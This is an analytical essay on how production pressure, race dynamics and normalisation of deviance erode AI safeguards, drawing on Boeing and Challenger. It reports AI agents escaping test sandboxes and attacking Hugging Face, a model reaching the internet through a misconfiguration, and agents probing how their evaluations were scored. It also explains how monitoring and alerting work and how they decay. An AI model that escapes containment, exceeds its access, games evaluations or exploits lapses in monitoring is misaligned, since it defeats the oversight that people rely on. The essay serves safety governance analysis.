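# How organisational pressure weakens AI safeguards, and how incentives can reward finding problems

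## How AI safeguards depend on the decisions of staff and managers

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or catch harm from an AI system. Some safeguards are software, such as a program that blocks dangerous answers, and others are rules, such as a company's commitment not to release a model that can do certain things. All of them depend on people, who choose which tests to run and how many staff to assign, read the alerts, and decide whether a bad result justifies delaying a launch. These people work under production pressure, the push from schedules, budgets and competitors to deliver. So even a well-engineered safeguard can fail because nobody ran it for long enough or acted on the result.

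Researchers who study industrial accidents have long held that organisational pressure weakens safeguards in the same regular ways in a reactor, a bank or a software company. California made a version of this claim when it sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spoke of 80 incidents and of an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and a trial may not support them. A more hopeful claim, often made alongside the first, is that companies and lawmakers can redesign incentives to reward finding problems. Both claims matter most at the frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

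### The safeguards and the people around them

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give the model hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or ask it for dangerous instructions and check whether it refuses. In red-teaming, specialists try to get past a model's safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questions. A sandbox is a sealed set of test computers, with no open route to the outside world, where a model can run code without affecting real systems. In monitoring, software scans a model's actions as it works and passes suspicious ones to a person. A filter checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks dangerous ones.

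A release threshold is a written rule that sets out what a company must do when a model reaches a given level of capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the "Critical" level must have safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, has a similar scale. For example, a model can reach the top tier for cyber attacks by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and building working attacks on them, without human help.

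Research teams train the models, and product teams turn them into services, usually with a launch date to meet. Safety teams build the evaluations and monitoring, and some keep working on a model after launch. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) explained that its platform safety teams write the usage policies, monitor how models behave in use and pass what they learn back to colleagues at earlier stages. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a release needs, and executives can accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases and can delay one until the company has dealt with a safety concern. Outside evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the Californian nonprofit METR, test models by agreement with the developer and have no say over release.

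### One model from training to service

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment (use by customers). People start making decisions before the research stage, when they consider whether to train the model yet.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that he was delaying the start of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident had prompted him, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks a substantial loss in an industry where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff onto safety and security work, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing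 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Because no test result forced the delay, an executive who weighed the competition differently could, without triggering any warning, have started on schedule with fewer people working on safety.

In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. Many of these tasks involve running code, so engineers put the model in a sandbox and decide what the sandbox may connect to. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company during a security test. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" in testing by Irregular, a security startup, which had left the model able to reach the internet. If that account is right, the isolation technology worked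 as configured, but someone had configured it to allow internet access and no check caught the mistake in time.

OpenAI has described how it monitors its models in case containment fails. Small programs read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) for signs of trouble. Automated investigators then review the model's actions, its reasoning where they can see it, and the full sequence of events. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff get an alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A separate control stops the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese news site IT之家. Staff may therefore spend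 half an hour deciding whether to order a stop that takes only seconds.

The 30-minute rule is sensible because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on. But it still depends on somebody being awake, on that person not having seen a dozen false alarms the same week, and on managers who will forgive an unnecessary pause. It also depends on money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored, so a manager who is short of chips may be tempted to cut it.

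Companies also decide how much of their activity to monitor. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI extended its monitoring only after this incident, going beyond high-risk internal uses and frontier reinforcement learning to cover more of the work in which models use tools. When it replayed the recorded activity through the strengthened system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI ran this test itself, already knowing how the incident had unfolded, and the test could not establish whether staff would have acted on the alert. A live case in September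 is more reassuring about how staff respond. A model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

Once the model has taken shape, the safety teams evaluate it. OpenAI runs automated tests first, then checks the results with slower and more expensive methods such as expert red-teaming. In its governance framework, the company treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools and prompting may later bring out more. The result therefore depends on the time and skill put into the test. A team with three days might honestly report that a model is safely below a threshold, when a team with six weeks would find that the model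 had crossed it.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved senior staff to other teams. OpenAI told ETV Bharat that the team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). From outside, it is hard to say which account is closer to the truth. A reorganisation can change how much influence test results have inside a company even if the quality of the tests stays the same.

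Outsiders could check a developer's safeguards, but the developer decides what access they get. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek outside experts' input on its risk assessments. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that neither company would let the UK's AI Security Institute test its new models. This would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month. In November, however, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to work inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat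 Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

OpenAI's staff may already be using the model before customers see it, and the model may have access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. This raises the risk, but release thresholds only partly apply, because the governance framework covers internal use "in some cases". Anthropic has decided to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Like the training delay, this is a rule the company made for itself and could drop.

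OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads the reports, judges the remaining risk and advises the executives, who decide whether to release the model. Even when the evaluations are accurate and the model has plainly crossed a threshold, it can still be released if the executives reject the advice and the board committee lets that stand. The executives can also change the requirements. *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, published by The Decoder, noted that OpenAI's 2025 revision kept the option of adjusting its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. *Not For Private Gain* (2026), which is critical of OpenAI's corporate structure, says the board committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. However, there is evidence that staff concerns can influence release decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped the rollout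 of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers voiced safety concerns.

Staff and managers continue to make safety decisions after a model launches. Filters and monitors flag activity by real customers, and OpenAI's framework lists other ways problems may come to light, including employees, user complaints and the press. After an incident, the company investigates the root cause and "may" hold a retrospective "if needed". Every six months it decides whether to update its published safety report on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models quickly enough could therefore skip the update fairly often. The framework makes two legal entities, one American and one Irish, responsible for compliance, but it does not name a person or unit to answer for each model for as long as it is in service.

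### Whether safety belongs to the organisation or the technology

Systems safety, a branch of engineering, attributes failures of this sort to how machines, staff, budgets and habits affect one another. An engineer can test a part's strength or accuracy on its own, but in this view safety depends on the whole system, so an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. Preventing accidents therefore requires looking at the whole organisation, including who can stop the work and what they stand to lose by stopping it.

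The fullest recent statement of this view for AI is *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart, Geiger and Jacobs, 2026). (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.) One of its examples is a model that American health providers used to allocate extra care to high-risk patients. The developers used past spending to measure how ill patients were. Black patients spend less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underrated their needs, even though the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. The model could have predicted spending very well and done the same harm, because the fault lay in the choice of measure, which people made before there was a model to test.

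Kroll and colleagues identify six recurring patterns in disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger: organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, are always in a rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and shift blame to operators and users. They find the same patterns in AI, where company goals reward releases and safety reviewers cannot veto them. OpenAI partly fits this description, since its advisory group can only advise, but its board committee formally has the power to delay releases.

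Most AI safety research starts from the technology, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. It tries to make models better behaved, tests more searching and filters harder to evade. A good argument for this emphasis is that even the most conscientious organisation cannot act on a danger its instruments do not detect. The Hugging Face replay suggests that better instruments would have given OpenAI more than a day's warning. AI may also be a harder case than older industries. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it wants structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but that these are difficult to make as rigorous for AI because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Technology can also remove a point where people might fail. OpenAI's guidelines propose a system that pages an on-call employee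 and pauses the run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Kroll and colleagues reply that surprising behaviour is nothing new in complex software, and that a test is of little use if leaders ship the product after it fails. An automatic pause has the same weakness, since somebody sets its trigger and can loosen it when it goes off too often. But Kroll and colleagues argue from disasters that have already happened, and do not count the organisations that rushed just as much and had no accident, so we cannot tell from their examples how much pressure raises the odds of failure. They also decline to treat AI as a source of disaster in itself, which is hard to reconcile with an incident in which the agents' own conduct was the hazard. Better data on developers would help, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research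 Priorities* (2026) notes that organisational safety audits are not common.

The two views disagree more about what to fix first than about what to build. The right priority depends on whether safeguards fail more often because they cannot detect the problem or because people don't run them, underfund them or overrule them. The incidents of 2026 include both kinds of failure.

Kroll and colleagues cite a precedent from the software industry for a company changing its own incentives. Large internet companies employ site reliability engineers, who agree an "error budget" with management in advance. If a service promises to be available 99.9% of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the company delays launches of new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but they have to account for it afterwards, which discourages them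 from doing so. An engineer who wants to delay a launch can therefore point to a limit that the executives accepted before they had a launch to protect. The arrangement works partly because downtime costs the company money. Where the harm falls on other people, Kroll and colleagues expect that the commitment will have to come from outside, through regulation or public pressure.

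## Deadlines: what happens to safety tests when the release date is fixed

Production pressure weakens safeguards by making it harder to stop work. People under this pressure usually want the product to be safe and often believe that it is. But each extra day of checking causes a delay that colleagues, customers and investors notice immediately, while the harm it might prevent may never happen.

Most people who cut a safety test short don't think they are doing anything dangerous, whereas a reckless manager knows the danger and goes ahead anyway. Alaska White, who advises New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority on human factors, writes that people short of time or money are tempted to relax standards to "get the job done", and often feel justified or hardly notice. In White's account, the NASA managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 meant no harm and sincerely believed nothing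 was wrong. A company that blames only reckless individuals will therefore leave in place a schedule that pushes careful people towards the same decision.

Production pressure also differs from a lack of money, although the two often occur together. A poor company may skip a test because it cannot pay for it, but Boeing had the money. It made an estimated $12 million to $15 million on each 737 MAX and at its peak built 52 a month, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing was short of time, and each new order made the shortage worse. In 2018 it reportedly brought back about 600 retired employees to work on the production line. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether a bigger budget would help. A test team that needs four more weeks and cannot get them at any price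 is under production pressure.

### How a late start uses up the time for testing

Much of the safety testing happens near the end of a project because evaluators need a finished or nearly finished model. Suppose a developer plans nine weeks of training and four weeks of testing before a fixed launch date, and training overruns by three weeks. The testers now have one week. A one-third overrun in training has cut testing time by three quarters, even though nobody decided that safety mattered less.

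As a fixed release date approaches, testing is the only work the developer can still shorten, because the earlier work is already done. Testers can start on an unfinished version, but further training may change the model's behaviour, so their results may not apply to the version the company releases. Late testing also leaves little time for repairs. In 2018 Boeing employees working on flight simulators for the 737 MAX complained to one another about the number of faults, and one counted 180 discrepancy reports on a simulator near London. Another wrote that the schedule "simply did not permit for any corrective actions". Boeing later said that the simulators worked effectively and that the messages dated from early in their service life.

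Shortening a test period makes rare failures easier to miss. If a failure appears at random once in 1,000 runs, each run has a 99.9% chance of going well, and the chance of seeing the failure at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. A team that can run and check 100 tests a day completes 3,000 runs in six working weeks, which gives it a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If a fixed release date cuts testing to one week, the team completes 500 runs and the chance falls to 39%.

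Short tests mostly miss rare failures. A test of 500 runs has a more than 99% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in 100 runs, so a hurried team still finds obvious faults and may conclude that its process works. But the same test has about a 95% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. The team can then truthfully report that it saw nothing dangerous, even though 500 clean runs only rule out failure rates above about one in 167, at 95% confidence. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses could go undetected, and if customers use the model a million times a day, it will happen about 1,000 times a day.

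The calculation holds only if each run gives the failure a fresh chance to appear. Three thousand repetitions of the same ten prompts reveal much less, and no number of runs will expose a failure in a situation that the testers did not think to try. A rich developer can run thousands of tests side by side, so the computing may take hours rather than weeks. But people still have to devise the tests, read the unusual results and work out whether a failure is real, and extra computers speed up that work only a little. If the testers find a failure and the developer changes the model, the testers have to start the count again.

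### Why competitors choose early dates

Companies set their own launch dates and could in principle postpone them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of why they might not. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI, which is assumed to transform the world. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

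A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the expected loss when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, the equilibrium is full safety.

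With µ at 1 and enmity at its maximum, two teams each settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk in this example, because each team then does best by taking full precautions.

Knowing more about rivals can also increase the risk. In the model, if every team knows how capable the others are, the chance of disaster with two fully hostile teams rises from 50% to 67%. The leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is few when the second team is close behind. Similarly, a developer that learns that a rival is nearly ready to launch has a reason to bring its own release date forward and give up some weeks of testing.

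Adding teams makes the race safer in the exceptional case where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

The percentages depend entirely on the scales that Armstrong and colleagues chose, and they call their model simplified. It can explain why a release date might be too early, but it cannot be used to calculate how early. Teams in the model choose once, compete for a single prize and cannot stop, whereas AI companies today release new models every few months, and a company that comes second can still sell its product. A company can also lose customers after a rushed release, which gives it a reason for caution that the model leaves out. Later work has often kept the assumption that precautions slow development. In *To regulate or not*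 (2019), for example, safe development is both slower and more expensive. Precautions do not always slow development, since a good test can save a developer from having to withdraw a product.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race over time. Two firms improve their technology until each decides to stop, and each advance by the leader adds to the risk of a disaster that would end profits for both. While that risk is small compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is large, each would rather stop if the other does too. If each can see immediately when the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may keep racing until the disaster happens.

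In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, information helps firms because it concerns a rival's decision to stop, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' work learned how strong their rivals were. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms trust each other only moderately, faster news can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop. Their paper opens with remarks from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both favoured a pause if every competitor joined, though Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

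There is a little evidence on whether people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied the race would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

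The researchers had predicted that players facing a higher maximum risk would be more careful, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players did tend to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more willing to take risks, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not in another. The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them. Volunteers in a game are also in a very different position from executives planning a launch. The findings still fit the idea that people cut precautions in response to what rivals do, and not simply because they like risk.

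*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that a race would encourage secrecy and leave less time and money for research on making such systems pursue the goals their makers intend. These are predictions, and companies that have already faced deadlines provide better evidence of their effects.

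### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is unusually well documented because congressional investigators obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, played a central part in both crashes.

Boeing launched the MAX under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. Managers put clocks counting down to the first power-up and the first flight in the conference room where senior staff held technical reviews. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he wanted the clocks to generate excitement. He also said one of the programme's mantras was "the value of a day".

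In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that assembled the MAX, emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme. Thirty-eight unfinished aircraft stood outside the factory. Pierson wrote that the staff were exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading them to bypass established procedures, "either deliberately or unconsciously". He asked Campbell to pause the line so that the staff could catch up.

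Campbell answered the next morning that quality came before schedule, but the two men did not meet for another five weeks. Pierson says he told Campbell that the military would stop work in such conditions, and that Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing did not slow the line until April 2019, after the second crash, when it cut output from 52 aircraft a month to 42. It stopped production in January 2020 because it had about 400 aircraft in storage and did not know when regulators would let the MAX fly again.

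The FAA lets some Boeing employees check aircraft on its behalf. Boeing surveyed the unit that does this work in November 2016, at the height of the 737 MAX's certification, and more than 520 people took part. Of the respondents who represented the FAA, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had faced more than one such situation. The causes they identified included heavy workloads, the schedule, and the confusion of acting for the regulator while also serving as Boeing's experts.

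Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the hearings, told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure, and that competitive pressure never took priority over safety. Boeing's chief engineer cited training for managers and audits that the FAA had accepted. These answers are relevant, but a reporting procedure only helps if people trust it enough to use it. The survey recorded what people felt, so it does not show how many approvals they would have refused if they had felt free to.

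The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, acknowledge that there is no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either crash. Pierson had no part in designing the aircraft and did not know about the flaws in MCAS. The committee's case that pressure affected safety rests more on design and training decisions. For example, Boeing pressed regulators and airlines not to require simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737, because the requirement would have made the MAX harder to sell. Cost and marketing mattered there at least as much as any deadline. Boeing's records therefore show that managers put the schedule ahead of a specific request to stop, but not that a slower schedule would have prevented the crashes.

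### Shorter tests at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Evidence about deadlines at AI companies is thinner, and much of it comes from anonymous sources in newspaper reports. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that staff were under pressure to rush a new procedure for catching catastrophic risks, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was tight and the company was rethinking its approach.

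In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, after previously allowing months. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said it took two months to discover some dangerous capabilities. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

That reply is partly convincing, because a team with good software can do in a few days what once took people weeks. But it does not fully answer the GPT-4 tester's point. If people needed two months to think of the right question, faster software would not necessarily have led them to it. Neither newspaper identified a harm that a longer test would have prevented. These reports are good evidence that test periods became shorter and that some testers were unhappy, but weaker evidence about the consequences.

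### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

The most serious recent case is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which happened during cybersecurity evaluations. On 29 September the New York Times reported that two employees had raised an alarm with executives months earlier. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carried the first part of the account, and the Indian newspaper DT Next printed more of it.

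The Times saw emails in which OpenAI employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees, whom the newspaper did not name, said OpenAI then added no security measures. They also said staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had dismissed those concerns or acted on them too slowly.

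OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising safety issues. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its AI development. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read the newspaper's account with some care, but in his reported reply Pusateri did not deny that the exchange took place.

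Deadlines seem to have done damage here that a count of test runs would miss. The employees wanted someone to watch the runs more closely, not more runs, while the executives wanted the tests finished. A test of a model's hacking ability is itself dangerous if nobody is watching it, so a company that rushes through testing to reach launch can create a hazard.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report of 26 August showed that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, so staff had weeks in which they might have noticed it. OpenAI described the incident as a failure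 of alignment as much as of security, because the models were pursuing something other than what their developers intended and the barriers around them were too weak.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards in the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models were running "under reduced safeguards". Evaluators often relax some safeguards on purpose to find out what a model can do without them, so reduced safeguards alone are not a sign of haste. But this does not explain why the company did not more closely monitor models that it had deliberately made less restricted. The technical report's plan of action includes better monitoring and alerts, which is close to what the two employees had reportedly requested.

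Two outside organisations, METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, published their own analysis on the same day. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored and were less interested in stealing the answers. OpenAI had asked both organisations to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. In an update to its first post on the incident, OpenAI (2026) had described their task as assessing the models' behaviour. They therefore could not judge whether the release schedule had led executives to dismiss warnings months earlier.

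No published document establishes that the deadline caused the incident. The emails, as the Times described them, connect the schedule to a decision not to change the monitoring, and OpenAI's report establishes that the company missed warning signs. A link between the deadline and the incident is plausible, but it rests on the employees' word and on inference. The deadline's role is harder to judge because Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models left test environments and attacked outside systems. All four companies may have been hurrying for the same reasons, or the technical problem may be so difficult that even a company that takes its time could fail to solve it.

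### The pauses of 2026 and the cost of delay

Release dates do not always take priority. For two weeks in August 2026, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI halted training again, and a few days later it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, DT Next reported.

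The shelved release is the strongest counter-example, since researchers objected and the product did not go out. OpenAI also acted on safety grounds, whereas Boeing stopped its production line for other reasons. The training pauses are harder to interpret. A pause early in a project gives testers more time only if the launch date also moves. Otherwise, like any other delay in training, it reduces the time for testing.

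OpenAI's pauses also followed an attack on another company that had set off a worldwide argument about AI safety, when a second incident would have been especially damaging. The pauses may show that the company had learned something, but they could equally reflect a period when stopping was, unusually, less risky for the company than continuing. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run is better evidence of lasting change because, according to Amodei, no particular incident prompted it. OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators the same month may also help, because people who work inside the company for months can start looking for problems before the final weeks of a project.

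Delaying a release still has drawbacks. A useful product reaches people later, and staff and expensive computers may stand idle. In 2018, when workers at Boeing's plant asked about stopping the line to catch up, managers refused because it would affect suppliers, airlines and the share price. But an employee on the simulator programme had argued that May that a delay would cost less than pressing on. Boeing later had to put some 400 finished aircraft into storage, which suggests that its managers had greatly underestimated the cost of continuing.

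A more worrying objection is that a careful developer that slows down on its own may hand the lead to a careless one. Supporters of racing towards AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject that description, arguing that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If they are right, slowing down may make rivals less likely to race, even though it gives them a head start. If rivals would race anyway, the objection still mostly holds.

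The argument about cost is stronger against a delay when a developer has already done a lot of testing. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, going from 500 runs to 3,000 raises the chance of finding it from 39% to 95%. Another 3,000 runs raise it only to 99.8%. A developer that has tested for six weeks can reasonably ask what six more would add, but one that has tested for a week has much less excuse to stop. Developers could settle part of the question before they are under pressure, by deciding how rare a failure their tests should be able to find and setting a launch date that allows enough runs to find it.

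## Normalisation of deviance: how known problems come to be accepted

A company can set good safety rules well before a launch and still lose them gradually. Staff depart from a rule once, perhaps for a good reason, and nothing bad happens. The next departure is easier to justify, and after a few more they may stop thinking of it as a departure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing the seven people on board. By "deviance" she meant a departure from a safety standard, whatever the motive.

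The rival "amoral calculator" model explains such disasters as deliberate rule-breaking: managers knowingly violate a safety standard because they expect to gain more than they lose. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) follows Vaughan in rejecting this account of Challenger. The people who approved the launch were competent and experienced, but for years their organisation had given them information that made a false belief look reasonable. A heavier fine might deter managers who break rules deliberately, but it does little to deter those who think they are following them. For the same reason, Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules and compliance checks will be enough on their own.

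Normalisation is hard to tell apart from honest learning. Safety rules for a new technology are partly guesses, and some turn out to be too strict. An organisation may relax a rule because it has learned more about the hazard, or only because nothing has gone wrong so far, which is normalisation. The two look much the same from outside, since in both cases the rule gets looser and the people responsible can give reasons.

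### How Challenger's damaged seals became acceptable

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints to keep hot gas in. NASA's design goal was that no joint should ever fail. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. By Challenger's last launch, they had found O-ring damage on 14 of 24 flights, according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an overview of research on how safety margins shrink.

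Engineers openly measured and recorded the damage and looked for an explanation, and each time the shuttle came home safely. They came to expect the erosion because earlier flights had survived it. A familiar amount of damage then raised no new questions, and they could compare slightly worse damage with the previous flight's instead of with the original design. The joint was a "criticality 1" item, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle, so managers signed formal waivers to keep flying. The departure from the standard was therefore documented and followed the proper procedure.

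On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning was below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against the launch in an emergency teleconference with NASA because they feared the O-rings would not seal in the cold. NASA officials challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer among themselves, then withdrew the company's objection. Challenger took off the next day and broke apart after 73 seconds.

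Barkett and colleagues describe a reversal of the burden of proof. NASA originally had to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted a delay had to show that the launch was unsafe. Thiokol's engineers had data from too few cold flights to do that. The same shortage of data would have prevented anyone from proving that a freezing launch was safe, but no one at the meeting had to provide that proof.

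The record of past flights was also much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if all 24 had taken place under identical conditions, their success would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 12%, or roughly one flight in eight. And no shuttle had launched in such cold before. Each clean flight is some evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues' description of the step from "no disaster yet" to "safe" as logically invalid slightly overstates the point. But 24 flights are very little evidence when a failure could kill the crew.

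NASA later made a similar mistake. Foam had broken off the external fuel tank on several flights without serious consequences, and staff came to treat it as a maintenance issue, although the shuttle's design did not allow for it. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book was published, a piece of foam damaged the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle burned up on re-entry.

### Drift under cost and workload pressure

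Vaughan's account explains how people get used to a departure, but not why departures so often go in the same direction. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an answer in 1997. He pictured an organisation as moving inside a space with three boundaries. It goes out of business if it produces too little, fails to keep up if it demands more work than its staff and equipment can handle, and has an accident if it takes too many risks.

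People inside this space constantly make small adjustments. Managers look for savings, which pushes the work away from the first boundary, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which pushes it away from the second. Both pressures push the work towards the third, the safety boundary. Staff and managers feel the first two boundaries every day in budgets and working hours, but the safety boundary is hard to see and can move, so the organisation may find it only by crossing it. Rasmussen called this movement "drift to danger".

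Suppose that ten people at an AI company review alerts from the software that monitors its models. The number of alerts doubles, so a manager sets the software to send them only for more suspicious behaviour. Two of the reviewers go to help with a launch. The other eight notice that the last 50 alerts of one type were false, so they start closing that type unread. Each change saves money or effort, and nobody chooses to stop monitoring the models. For months nothing goes wrong. Then a model does something serious, and the alert looks like the previous 50.

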